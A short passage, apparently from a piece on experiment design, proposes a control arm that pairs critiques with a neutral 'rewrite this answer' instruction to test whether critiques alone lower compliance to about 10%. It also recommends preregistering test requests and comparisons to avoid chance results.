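Under the first pattern, critiques might still be able to produce the change on their own. Another arm could test this by pairing the original critiques with a neutral instruction such as "rewrite this answer". If compliance still fell to about 10%, the critiques would be sufficient for the change but not necessary.

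Developers should choose the test requests, the comparisons and the smallest difference that matters before the first run, much as İşcan preregistered his decision rules. With five arms and dozens of request types, some comparison is likely to favour the critiques by chance.
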